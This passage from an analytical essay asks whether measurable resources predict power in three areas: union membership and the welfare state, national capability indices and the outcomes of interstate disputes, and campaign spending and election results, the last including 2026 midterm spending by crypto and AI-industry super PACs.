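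Studies with better research designs don't always find stronger effects either. Several compare workplaces where a union narrowly won a recognition vote with workplaces where it narrowly lost, which is close to a randomized experiment, and find little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote probably means the workers didn't expect much from the union, so those workplaces are a poor guide to the rest.

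This evidence supports the market route, in which union membership narrows the spread of incomes. It doesn't isolate the political route, because none of the estimates separates benefits won through left governments from raises won through bargaining.

### Few members, near-total coverage

France has one of the lowest union densities in Western Europe, at 10.1% in 2019, the latest OECD figure. Yet collective agreements covered 98% of French employees in 2024, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*. The table compares France with other countries. Its union densities come from the OECD database, some of them via worker-participation.eu, a site on European labor relations. The figures are from slightly different years, so the last column is approximate.

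| | Union density | Bargaining coverage | Covered employees per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10.1% | 98.0% | 9.7 |
| Germany | 14.1% | 49.0% | 3.5 |
| Estonia | 5.6% | 19.1% | 3.4 |
| Hungary | 7.4% | 20.4% | 2.8 |
| OECD average | 15% | 33.6% | 2.2 |

French coverage comes from industry-level bargaining. Unions and an employers' association sign an agreement that applies to everyone who works for the association's member firms, whether or not they belong to a union. The government can then extend it to the industry's remaining firms. Organized employers alone do not ensure high coverage. Estonia also has high employer membership and few union members, but its coverage is under 20%.

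In the United Kingdom, union density and bargaining coverage fell together. Density averaged 40% in the British surveys from 1969 to 1995 that Bradley and colleagues used, and it is now 22%. Coverage dropped steeply after reforms in the 1980s limited industry-wide bargaining. Without industry agreements, a union that loses its members in a firm usually loses the contract too.

The inequality data give some support to union density, rather than collective agreement coverage, as the better indicator of French workers' power. In Bradley and colleagues' surveys, which ran from 1979 to 1994 for France, the average Gini before taxes and benefits was 39.4 in France and 39.8 in the United States. That similarity is about what one would predict from union densities of 12% and 17%, whereas near-universal agreements would suggest a much lower French figure. Unemployment may explain part of France's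 high figure, since an agreement on pay does little for a household where nobody has a job.

The OECD warns that high collective bargaining coverage can hide weak unions, and that some of the collective agreements have expired but remain legally valid. French unions have repeatedly mobilized workers for mass actions despite their low membership, according to worker-participation.eu. They can probably do more than their density suggests but less than their coverage suggests.

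Korpi treated institutions such as bargaining systems as a reflection of the current balance of power. Refslund and Arnholtz argue that an institution can outlast the balance that produced it and become a resource itself, alongside workers' ability to disrupt production, their organizations, their ideas and their allies. But they warn unions against relying on institutions alone. In Greece, for example, bargaining coverage was down to 13.1% in 2017 after major reforms, no higher than union membership. Coverage remains high in Sweden, but Fransson and Kjellberg (2026) describe a debate there about how to get unions into workplaces in industries with few members.

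### Employers who wanted social insurance

A more basic objection is that employers may have wanted the welfare state themselves. Peter Swenson argued that a company that pays for benefits such as sick leave has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and that compulsory social insurance removes this disadvantage by charging both. Torben Iversen and David Soskice added that workers will train for skills useful in only one industry if they have good insurance against losing their jobs. If either argument is right, countries with strong unions could have generous benefits even if the unions had little influence on them.

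In *Power resources and employer-centered approaches in explanations of welfare states*, Korpi (2006) replied by sorting employers into protagonists, who push for a reform; consenters, who accept it; and antagonists, who oppose it. He concluded that employers had often been antagonists, sometimes consenters and very rarely protagonists.

His own argument about anticipated reactions makes the sorting difficult. An employer who expects a left government to legislate anyway has good reason to support a mild version of the law early, and will then look like a protagonist in the records. To tell such an employer from a real protagonist, a historian would need to know what employers asked for before labor was a threat, or in places where it never became one.

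### Who defends the benefits?

Paul Pierson objects that unions and left parties may have built welfare programs but no longer matter much to their survival. He argues that once a program exists, the pensioners, patients or parents who benefit from it will vote against a government that cuts it. Researchers call this view the "new politics" of the welfare state.

Studies of social spending seem to show that class-based parties play little or no role in cutting the welfare state, as Korpi (2003) acknowledges in *Welfare-State Regress in Western Europe*. But spending is a poor measure of cuts. Suppose that 5 workers in 100 are unemployed and receive 80% of their old wage, which costs the equivalent of 4 wages. If unemployment then doubles and the government cuts the benefit to 60%, spending rises by half, to 6 wages, even though each unemployed person gets a quarter less.

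In *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, Korpi and Palme (2003) examined the benefits people were legally entitled to in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. They found substantial cuts in several countries. Which parties governed still affected the cuts after accounting for economic conditions, globalization and the number of points at which opponents could block a law.

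After studying about half a century of data, Evelyne Huber and Stephens concluded in 2001 that power resources were decisive in building the postwar welfare states but had stopped being so in recent decades, according to Campillo and Sola. This finding carries some weight because Stephens is one of the theory's founders. It also fits a weakening earlier in the theory's causal chain, since unions' ties to social democratic parties have loosened and some workers now vote for the far right.

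Pierson's mechanism could explain why the effect faded. If conservative governments are afraid to cut popular programs and left governments can't afford to expand them, it matters less which is in office, even though earlier left governments still shape what people receive. Bradley and colleagues' measure gives a year of left government in 1950 the same weight as one in 1990, so it can't separate past from present influence.

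## Do measures of national capability predict who wins disputes?

Disputes between states have a recorded result more often than conflicts over welfare policy, where researchers have to infer who won from budgets and benefits. Researchers can therefore compare each side's resources with the outcome. The usual records are of *militarized interstate disputes*, in which one government openly and deliberately threatens, displays or uses force against another. These include explicit threats of war as well as wars themselves. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), a statistical study of how often pairs of states get into such disputes, takes this definition from the political scientist Zeev Maoz and colleagues.

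### The Composite Index of National Capability

Most researchers measure the two sides' resources with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer began in 1963 to collect data on wars. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) calls CINC the most common measure of a state's power in international relations and defines a state's score as the average of its shares of six world totals. The table calculates the score for two invented states, State A, which is large and poor, and State B, which is small and rich.

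| Share of the world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 15% | 2% |
| Urban population | 10% | 3% |
| Iron and steel production | 5% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 6% | 5% |
| Military personnel | 12% | 2% |
| Military spending | 6% | 8% |
| **CINC (average)** | **0.09** | **0.04** |

Researchers commonly compare two states using the *capability ratio*, which is one state's CINC divided by the sum of both states' CINCs. For State A it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 69%. This is a resource share, and it is natural to infer from it that A should usually get its way against B.

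Every item has the same weight, so one percentage point of the world's city dwellers counts for as much as one percentage point of its military spending. If A's share of military spending fell from 6% to 3% while its share of population rose from 15% to 18%, its score would still be 0.09. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls the weights in such aggregates essentially arbitrary, much as any figure for how many tanks equal one ally would be.

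The weights affect real rankings. In 2007 China had a CINC of 0.199 and the United States 0.142, a capability ratio of 58% for China. Few generals in either country would probably have put China's chance of winning a dispute between them that high. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, ranks the United States ahead in its 2025 Asia Power Index, with 80.5 points to China's 73.7. That index combines 131 indicators, but 45% of its weight goes to economic relationships, defense networks, and diplomatic and cultural influence. Because it already includes estimates of both resources and influence, it can't show whether one brings the other.

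Some of the raw figures behind CINC are also weak. The compilers can trace 95% of the energy figures to an identifiable source, but only 44% of those for iron and steel, and they give no quality ratings for military personnel or spending. Even an accurate spending figure measures input, and Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise it without adding military capability.

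### Barely better than guessing

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found that the capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. Their new measure, built from the same data, did better by an order of magnitude.

Kenkel and Carroll call their new measure the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* describes how they built it. They first filled the gaps in the capability data by *multiple imputation*, which means generating several plausible values for each missing figure. They then trained an *ensemble* of machine-learning models, a set of different models whose predictions they combined, on the completed data. They gave the models the components of CINC separately instead of as an average. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online teaching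 text on conflict research, the score is the probability that state A would win if it fought state B.

An "order of magnitude" improvement in prediction can be smaller than it sounds. Probability forecasts are commonly scored by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, averaged over all cases. Lower is better. Leaving stalemates aside, a forecaster who gives each side a 50% chance in every dispute has a log loss of 0.693. One who always gives the favorite 55%, and is right 55% of the time, gets 0.688, an improvement of 0.7%. One who always gives the favorite 66%, and is right 66% of the time, gets 0.641, an improvement of 7.5%. This is about ten times the other improvement, but the forecaster still picks the wrong winner in about a third of disputes.

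Even so, part of the capability ratio's failure must come from how CINC combines its components, since combining the same figures differently improved the predictions. That could not have helped much if soldiers, steel and money had little to do with winning. CINC takes an average, which counts extra soldiers the same whether or not a state can equip them. A flexible model can give soldiers more weight when a state has the money to support them, if past disputes fit that pattern.

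The DOE score, though, uses a formula derived from past results rather than a simple count of holdings, so it can reflect anything that tends to accompany certain resources, such as better-trained officers in industrial countries. This does no harm to forecasting, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the resources themselves produced the victories. The score does have the definite scope that Baldwin asked for, since it concerns only the outcome of a militarized dispute between two named states.

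Carroll and Kenkel also reran earlier studies with DOE scores. In 2008, William Reed and colleagues had studied how the chance of conflict depends on the balance of power and on each state's share of the benefits from existing arrangements. With DOE scores, conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of benefits had most of the power, contrary to the original conclusions. Such a state has the most to gain from fighting and a good chance of winning. Carroll and Kenkel then replaced the standard measure in 18 other analyses that included power only as a background variable, on subjects from river treaties to the laws of war. This usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

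*The Balance of Power and War*, by contrast, reports that the available measures all correlate strongly, so switching between them is unlikely to make a massive difference. The two findings are compatible. Any sensible index puts the United States far above Fiji, and comparisons like that dominate a correlation across all states, but the measures can still disagree about a pair like A and B.

A researcher can also estimate strength from the results of disputes alone. *Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* (2015) does this with a Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors who have not all met. Each state has an unknown ability, and its chance of beating another is its own ability divided by the sum of the two. If X beats Y three times in four and Y beats Z two times in three, then X has three times Y's ability and Y has twice Z's, so X should beat Z six times in seven,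 even if they have never fought. This is the contest formula with m = 1, except that it uses abilities estimated from past wins instead of resources. Such estimates are useful for checking a resource index, but they can't replace one where there are no past disputes to learn from.

### Net resources

State A's CINC is high in large part because of its population, but a government has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on a foreign dispute. Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading for this reason and hide the weaknesses of countries such as China. As a simple substitute for a full account of assets and liabilities, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person.

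That product equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with twice as many people scores half as much. The measure uses GDP per person as a proxy for how much of a country's output is left after it meets its costs, rather than subtracting those costs directly.

*Surplus domestic product*, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, is GDP minus the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive. The table shows both measures for the two invented states, assuming that A has 900 million people, B has 120 million, and subsistence costs $1,000 per person per year.

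| Measure | State A | State B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.09 | 0.04 | 69% |
| GDP | $2.7 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 53% |
| Surplus domestic product | $1.8 trillion | $2.28 trillion | 44% |
| GDP (trillions) × GDP per person (thousands) | 8.1 | 48 | 14% |

A goes from clear favorite to heavy underdog even though its holdings don't change. For pairs like this, the choice between gross and net resources affects the prediction more than small errors in the data would.

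Beckley tested his measure on great-power wars and disputes from the past 200 years and found that it predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross indicators did. When he put it into studies published in leading journals over the previous five years, it improved the fit in most of them. He judged that fit on the same data used to estimate the models. Carroll and Kenkel also report predictions for unseen data, which is a harder test. The great-power record also contains few countries, and some appear repeatedly.

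His success in predicting outcomes doesn't show that the cost of supporting people is the reason. Rich countries also have better weapons, more schooling and more capable administrations, and GDP per person would reflect all of these. The DOE score may capture some of the same pattern without using GDP, since a flexible model with energy use and population as separate inputs can in effect calculate energy use per person.

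Surplus domestic product correlates so strongly with other measures that a general test of it is uninformative. The useful cases are disputes in which one side has the larger surplus and the other has the higher CINC score, as with A and B. A researcher would also need to show that the results don't depend on the subsistence figure, since A would have the larger surplus if that figure were $300 per person instead of $1,000.

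Measures based on GDP also inherit its errors. Kitchen gives the example of Nigeria, whose GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians updated their method. Because Beckley's formula squares GDP, the same revision would multiply Nigeria's score by about 3.6.

None of these totals accounts for where a dispute takes place, so a single national score can't be right for both a border dispute and an overseas one. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers misjudge relative power when they ignore the *loss-of-strength gradient*, the decline in a state's usable strength with distance from home. If A loses 10% of its strength with every 1,000 kilometers, its CINC of 0.09 falls to about 0.059 in a dispute on B's border 4,000 kilometers away, and its capability ratio falls from 69% to 60%. If it loses 20% per 1,000 kilometers, B is slightly stronger there.

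### Resolve

Even a better count of resources leaves out how much each side cares about the dispute. Maoz (1983) studied 164 disputes between 1816 and 1976 in *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes*. He found that outcomes were unrelated to the two sides' capabilities but related to their resolve, meaning their willingness to accept losses and run risks to get what they want.

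An example shows how this can happen. Two states dispute an island, and a war would bring each of them losses of 20, whoever won. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning but values the island at only 20. Its expected gain from fighting is 14, which is less than its losses, so it prefers to give way. The weaker state has only a 30% chance but values the island at 100. Its expected gain is 30, which is more than its losses, so it is willing to fight. If each side knows this about the other, the weaker state gets the island without a war. As in the earlier contests with unequal stakes, a disadvantage in resources matters less to the side that has more to lose.

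Resolve is much harder to measure than steel production. To avoid the mistake Baldwin found in explanations of Vietnam, researchers need evidence of resolve from before the outcome, such as whether the disputed land is home to a state's own people or whether its leaders have staked their careers on it.

Moving first is another possible sign of resolve, because a government that starts a dispute presumably cares about the issue. The Bradley–Terry study found that moving first brought little advantage in wars but a substantial one in lower-level disputes. This may be because resolve matters most when the two sides are exchanging threats, while capabilities matter more once they are fighting. A simpler explanation is that governments start the disputes they expect to win. The same study found that democracy helps states win only in certain contexts and impairs their fighting ability in others,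 so adding a general bonus for type of government to a resource index would not fix its predictions either.

Kitchen adds that a powerful but less committed state may win the first dispute and then lose interest, while its opponent keeps returning to the issue. A dataset that treats each dispute separately would record a win for the powerful state, even if that state eventually loses what it was defending.

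He also argues that a lost war does not prove that the loser was less powerful, since power is a matter of probability. Few people, he notes, would call the United States weaker than North Vietnam in the 1960s. This is a fair defense of a resource index against one surprising defeat, but not against Carroll and Kenkel's result, which comes from the whole record of disputes. An index that gives the right odds can miss many individual outcomes, but over a long record it has to predict outcomes clearly better than guessing.

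### Allies

States often fight in coalitions. Kenkel and Ramsay (2025) argue in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* that a coalition's strength depends on its members' effort as well as their capabilities, so the obvious method of adding up those capabilities is wrong. Members compete with one another and are tempted to *free ride*, which means leaving the effort to others while still receiving the benefit.

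In an extreme case, gaining an ally does not improve a side's chances of winning. Take the contest in which each side values the prize at $100 and spends $25, and suppose one side gains an ally that would also receive $100 worth of benefit from a victory. Each ally decides when to stop spending based on their combined total, so together they spend $25, the same as one would have spent alone. The coalition has twice the resources, but its odds are still even. Real allies usually add something, since two countries can raise one division each more easily than one country can raise two, but their combined effort can still fall well short of the sum of what each would have done alone.

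Nobody observes effort directly, so Kenkel and Ramsay infer it using a model in which states first bargain and then, if bargaining fails, choose how hard to fight. They estimate the model's parameters by finding the values that best reproduce which real disputes escalated and who won them. The two most important parameters are a state's *force multiplier*, which is how effectively it turns material resources into military strength, and its *audience costs*, which are the political damage its leaders suffer at home for backing down. Audience costs are one source of resolve.

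Population and economic characteristics were the most important influences on military effectiveness, ahead of type of government and geopolitical circumstances. So material resources seem to matter a great deal once the analysis accounts for effort, which is hard to reconcile with Maoz's finding that capabilities made no difference. This conclusion depends on the model being roughly right about how states choose their effort, and a different model could change the estimated importance of each factor.

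Kenkel and Ramsay also used the model to ask whether the United States could have changed the course of the two world wars by joining earlier. *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, a summary of the study, reports that earlier American involvement could plausibly have changed the outcomes, even though allies might have responded by doing less, because the estimated American force multiplier is high.

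### Disputes that never start

All these tests cover only disputes in which a government threatened, displayed or used force. They miss cases where a weak state quietly accepts a neighbor's demand, although these may be the clearest examples of the neighbor's army having influence. Korpi made the same argument about strong unions that rarely need to strike.

Leaving out disagreements that end before anyone makes a threat can make resources look much less useful than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements between states, one side is far stronger in 60 and the sides are nearly equal in 40. In 50 of the lopsided cases, the weaker state gives in before anyone makes a threat. The other 10 become disputes, and the stronger side wins just 6 of them because only unusually determined or well-placed weak states hold out. All 40 close cases also become disputes, and the stronger side wins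 22. The stronger side therefore wins 28 of the 50 disputes in the dataset, or 56%, but gets its way in 78 of the 100 disagreements.

Some evidence suggests that unevenly matched states fight each other less. *The Balance of Power and War* analyzes pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, controlling for distance, shared borders and the presence of a major power. Pairs with a larger gap in CINC had fewer militarized confrontations, but the stronger state was more likely to start one. The estimates imply that a state with ten times its rival's CINC has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state whose CINC equals its rival's. The paper treats the two results as a puzzle because they support opposing theories about whether a balance of power keeps the peace. They can both be true, however, if large gaps make confrontations rarer and the stronger side starts most of those that remain.

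Early yielding would produce this pattern, but so would having nothing to fight about. A great power and a small, distant country may leave each other alone because neither wants anything the other has. The estimated effects are also tiny in practical terms, because almost any pair of countries is very unlikely to have a confrontation in a given year.

The missing disputes don't fully explain the capability ratio's poor predictions, because Carroll and Kenkel tested the DOE score on the same kind of record, with the same cases missing, and it did far better. But the omission does limit how far researchers can trust the DOE score outside that record. Its models were trained on states that chose to stand their ground, and researchers then apply it to every pair of states, including those in which the weaker side would give in before a dispute began. For such pairs it may well understate the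 stronger side's chances. Kenkel and Ramsay's model partly addresses this by including the decision to escalate, but it too starts from recorded disputes. To go further, researchers would need a record of demands that governments met without any threat of force, and many of those demands were probably private.

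## Does campaign money win elections?

Candidates who spend more than their opponents usually win. The Institute for Free Speech (2009), an advocacy group that opposes limits on campaign money, looked at more than 5,000 challengers who ran for the US House of Representatives between 1972 and 2006. About half of them spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) plots each candidate's share of the votes in a district against their share of the spending, for elections in France and Britain. In most of these elections, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

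Better-funded candidates usually win, though Kamala Harris's defeat in 2024 looks like an exception. They could win most of the time even if campaign money had no effect, so this pattern alone doesn't show that money is a good indicator of power in elections.

### Why the raw pattern misleads

A *selection effect* is a misleading pattern that arises when resources go to cases already likely to be won. Suppose money never changes a vote. In 80 of 100 races, one candidate is popular enough to have a 95% chance of winning, and donors who want a grateful winner give that candidate most of their money. The other 20 races are even, and the candidate who raises slightly more wins half of them. The better-funded candidate then wins 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100 races.

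Some donors back candidates who are already likely to win. In New York City's 2025 primary, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent more than $6 million supporting safe incumbents, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, points out that strong challengers would also get both more money and more votes even if campaign spending had no effect on the result.

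There is also *reverse causation*, in which the expected result determines the spending. Suppose that each $1 million an incumbent spends adds three percentage points to their vote share. One incumbent would get 64% without campaigning, spends $200,000 and finishes with 64.6%. Another would get 48%, fears losing, spends $1 million and wins with 51%. The second incumbent spent five times as much and got a much smaller share, so spending appears to lose votes in a simple comparison, even though it saved the second incumbent's seat.

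Likely winners tend to attract more donations, which makes money look more effective than it is. Candidates also spend more when they fear losing, which makes it look less effective. Both biases can be present in the same data, so researchers need differences in spending that are unrelated to how well the candidates would have done anyway.

### Four American approaches

In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, Jacobson (1978) analyzed House and Senate races from 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending affected the result much more than incumbents' spending did. This is plausible because voters usually know the incumbent already. But incumbents spending more when they fear losing would produce the same finding, and Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno argued that this had hidden the effect of incumbents' money.

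They tried to correct for it with an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how much a candidate spends but has no other connection to the result. They used the incumbent's spending in the previous election. But an incumbent who was in trouble last time may well be in trouble again, so past spending probably does have other connections to the result. Jacobson replied in 1990 that their model had serious weaknesses and that newer data supported his original finding.

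Levitt looked at House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. Suppose challenger A spends $500,000 and gets 48% of the vote, while challenger B, in another district, spends $200,000 and gets 40%. Comparing them suggests that an extra $300,000 adds eight points. If B runs again against the same incumbent, spends $500,000 and gets 41%, the better estimate is one point. The other seven points come from differences between the two challengers or their districts.

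Levitt's estimates for challengers were about a tenth the size of earlier ones, and he concluded that spending had an extremely small effect, regardless of who spent the money. His method controls only for what stayed the same between two contests. Perhaps the challenger raised more the second time because the incumbent had become unpopular. In *The petit effect of campaign spending on votes*, François, Visser and Wilner (2022) mention the related criticism that it is unclear why spending differed between the contests.

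Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, used instruments such as candidates' personal wealth, which makes a campaign easier to fund. He found that spending helps incumbents win, and inferred that significantly more of them might lose if both candidates spent the same amount. His estimate is valid only if wealth affects votes solely through spending, which would be false if rich candidates were also better known. Levitt had argued in 1995 that closing the spending gap would change less than people expected.

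Field experiments avoid the problem of who attracts money, because researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined many of these experiments in 2018. According to *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Cagé and Bekkouche, 2018), an earlier version of the French study, Kalla and Broockman concluded that contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. This is strong evidence about persuasion but weaker evidence about the effect of a campaign's whole budget, since campaigns also spend money on getting supporters to vote, and a candidate with no money might remain unknown.

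### A French ban on company donations

Bekkouche and colleagues studied a change in French law that provided a clearer reason why campaign spending varied. In January 1995 France banned donations to candidates from companies and other organizations. President Jacques Chirac then called an early election in 1997, which left candidates who had relied on such donations little time to replace them. By 1997, a candidate's total revenue had fallen by about €0.60 for every euro of these donations received in 1993.

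The researchers followed 1,517 candidates who ran in both elections, using the 1993 donations as an instrument. A one-percentage-point increase in a candidate's share of the district's spending raised that candidate's votes, relative to abstentions, by 0.5–0.9%, or about 50 to 90 votes for someone with 10,000. One percentage point of a district's spending was €500 to €1,000, so each extra vote cost roughly €6 to €20.

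Bekkouche and colleagues found no link between the donations and changes in votes at earlier elections. There should have been one if companies had just been backing candidates whose parties were on the way up. Their result also held among right-wing candidates alone and among Socialists alone. The main weakness is that candidates who run twice are unusual. For instance, they were more likely than others to be mayors, and they spent more.

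The team separately estimated the price of a vote for each party, using data on French elections from 1993 and British ones from 1997. The mainstream right paid €7–11 for an extra vote in France, the Socialists €11–21 and the far-right National Front €29–93. In Britain, Labour and the Conservatives paid €4–8 and the anti-EU party UKIP €5–52. These estimates don't use the ban, so they are correlations. If they are roughly right, a euro bought the National Front far fewer votes than it bought its mainstream rivals. The researchers think stigma is part of the reason, because far-right spending brought more votes in districts where the far right had already done well.

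François and colleagues studied the same reforms and concluded that spending mattered less. They found no statistically significant effect of incumbents' spending and a small effect of challengers' spending. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as small. A French constituency of 100,000 people has a spending limit of about €53,000, before inflation adjustments. At €10 a vote, a candidate who went from spending nothing to the maximum would gain about 5,300 votes, which is enough to win a close seat but not a safe one.

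### Paying candidates back

Even a small effect on votes can change who holds office, partly because it changes who runs. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) compares French districts just above and just below 9,000 inhabitants. Local candidates in the larger districts face a spending limit, and the state repays their expenses, up to half of that limit, if they get more than 5% of the vote. Neither rule applies in the smaller districts.

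In elections to departmental councils, the rules cut an incumbent's chance of re-election by 14.5 percentage points. The previous runner-up gained 5.2 of those points, and candidates who had not run last time gained the other 9.3. Incumbents became 7.4 points less likely to run again and runners-up 8.4 points more likely. Incumbents who did run also lost votes.

The repayments seem to explain this. Broberg and colleagues found that spending limits had no effect in 1992 and 1994, when departmental candidates received no repayments. Few candidates were close to the limit in those years. The overall result fits Gerber's prediction that more incumbents would lose their seats if spending were more equal, although in France spending became more equal because challengers had more money.

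Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) studied spending limits in Brazilian municipal elections, using a jump in the formula that set the limits. According to Broberg and colleagues' summary, this study and a British one found that limits made races more competitive and reduced incumbents' advantage. The Brazilian and French results are compatible if the Brazilian limits were low enough to force candidates to spend less.

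### 160 years of British elections

Cagé and Dewitte (2025) collected the spending returns of British candidates from 1857 to 2017 for *It Takes Money to Make MPs*. Following the same people across elections, they found that a one-percentage-point rise in a candidate's share of constituency spending was associated with 1.1% more votes, or on average 119 votes for €905 (€7.60 each). They don't present this as the causal effect of money. A candidate who becomes more popular between elections may gain both donors and voters.

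The link between spending and votes was almost ten times stronger in 1997 than in 1886. Yet the average candidate's spending fell from the equivalent of 27 years of household earnings in the 1860s and 1870s to about two months' worth in recent elections. Anyone who measured money's influence by the amount spent would have concluded that it had almost disappeared.

Local radio seems to be part of the explanation. The government stopped licensing commercial stations between 1976 and 1980. Constituencies that got a station just before this freeze had one by the 1979 election, while similar constituencies didn't get theirs until 1980. An extra percentage point of spending share was associated with 0.3% more votes in constituencies without a station and 1.2% more in those with full coverage. Candidates couldn't buy radio advertisements, so Cagé and Dewitte think the stations amplified local campaigns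 by reporting on them.

The table sets out which of these estimates are causal.

| Study | Where the difference in money came from | Causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobson | Candidates' own fundraising | Doubtful, because of panic spending |
| Levitt | Changes between two contests with the same candidates | Only if nothing else relevant changed |
| Gerber | Personal wealth and similar advantages | Only if these affect votes through spending alone |
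| Kalla and Broockman | Random choice of voters to contact | Yes, for the contact tested |
| Bekkouche and colleagues, donation ban | A change in the law | Yes, for candidates who ran twice |
| Bekkouche and colleagues, price by party | Parties' and candidates' own decisions | No |
| Broberg and colleagues | A population threshold | Yes, for the rules but not for each euro |
| Avis and colleagues | A jump in the spending limit | Yes, for the limits |
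| Cagé and Dewitte | Changes in the same candidate's share of spending | No, except for how radio and broadband altered the link |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much candidates were already spending. Between 1972 and 1990, US House incumbents spent an average of $293,000 and challengers $136,000, according to figures that François and colleagues take from Levitt. One percent of their combined spending is about $4,300, several times the equivalent amount in a French district. Even if a percentage point of spending share brought the same number of votes in both countries, a dollar would bring far fewer in the United States.

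The same extra money changes a candidate's share of the total much less in a very expensive race. If two candidates have €50,000 each, another €10,000 raises one side's share from 50% to 54.5%. If they have €50 million each, the same €10,000 raises it to 50.005%. Bekkouche and colleagues found diminishing returns within France and Britain too, and suggest that these explain the tiny effects in American studies.

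Spending by two sides can also cancel out. If both candidates spend another €50,000, their vote shares stay the same. A researcher would see that the extra money brought no extra votes, although either candidate would have fallen behind if they had stopped spending. In Britain, spending by one major party generally took votes from the others.

The effect of money also depends on the type of race, apparently because voters know more about some candidates than others. The French repayment rules had no significant effect in municipal elections. Broberg and colleagues note that mayoral candidates are better known, spend more and share costs with the other people on their list. Cagé and Bekkouche estimate the price of a vote in municipal elections at €25–29, well above their estimates for mainstream parties in parliamentary elections. Voters can also go by party labels in an American general election,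 but not in a primary. Money should therefore help most when a little-known candidate runs in a cheap race, and least in a high-profile Senate race where both sides have plenty.

### Eighty-six wins in 93 races

Fairshake is a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. After the November 2026 US midterm elections, its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races with a clear or likely favorite from the competitive ones. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

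Suppose Fairshake had no influence, its 74 favorites each had a 97% chance of winning, and its 18 competitive races were coin tosses. It would still have expected to win about 81 of these 92 races (0.97 × 74 + 0.5 × 18). It won 84, a difference that chance could explain. Its 92% win rate almost entirely reflects how many safe candidates it chose.

With only 18 races, though, 10 wins is consistent with an underlying win rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, so the record doesn't show that its money was useless. Some favorites may have become favorites because early money discouraged stronger opponents. Jeffrey Winters argued that money matters most at this early stage, and a tally of election results can't capture that effect.

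About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side, but this is weaker evidence that money is ineffective than it seems. Donors spend most where their candidate is in danger, so large sums go to difficult races. One race, in Ohio, dominates the total. Crypto groups spent $64 million there to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. If he had narrowly lost, most of the money would have gone to the winning side.

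Brown had lost his seat in 2024, also after heavy crypto spending, and Fairshake claimed credit. The national mood explains the opposite results more easily than money does. Democrats won control of Congress in 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Fairshake and its affiliates had spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Money could have moved a few votes in Ohio both times without deciding either election.

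Crypto groups did better in primaries, as research on little-known candidates would predict. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. This supports that research only weakly, because the groups chose which candidates to back.

### AI money on both sides

A single win rate can't describe the AI groups' results because the groups opposed each other. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and investors, favors lighter regulation, while Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, favors tighter rules. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

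Their record in those races was mixed. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $600,000 in Colorado against a Republican congressman, who lost. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future helped a Republican win her primary, but she lost the election after a pro-regulation group, also funded by AI donors, spent $612,000 against her.

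The largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety law. Pro-regulation groups spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost with 35.01% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39.04%, according to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

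Bores lost even though his side had 70% of the AI money. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had also put $10 million behind Lasher, which brought the totals to about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him, not counting what the candidates raised themselves. With the money that even, a close result is unsurprising, and we can learn little from it about what either side's spending achieved.

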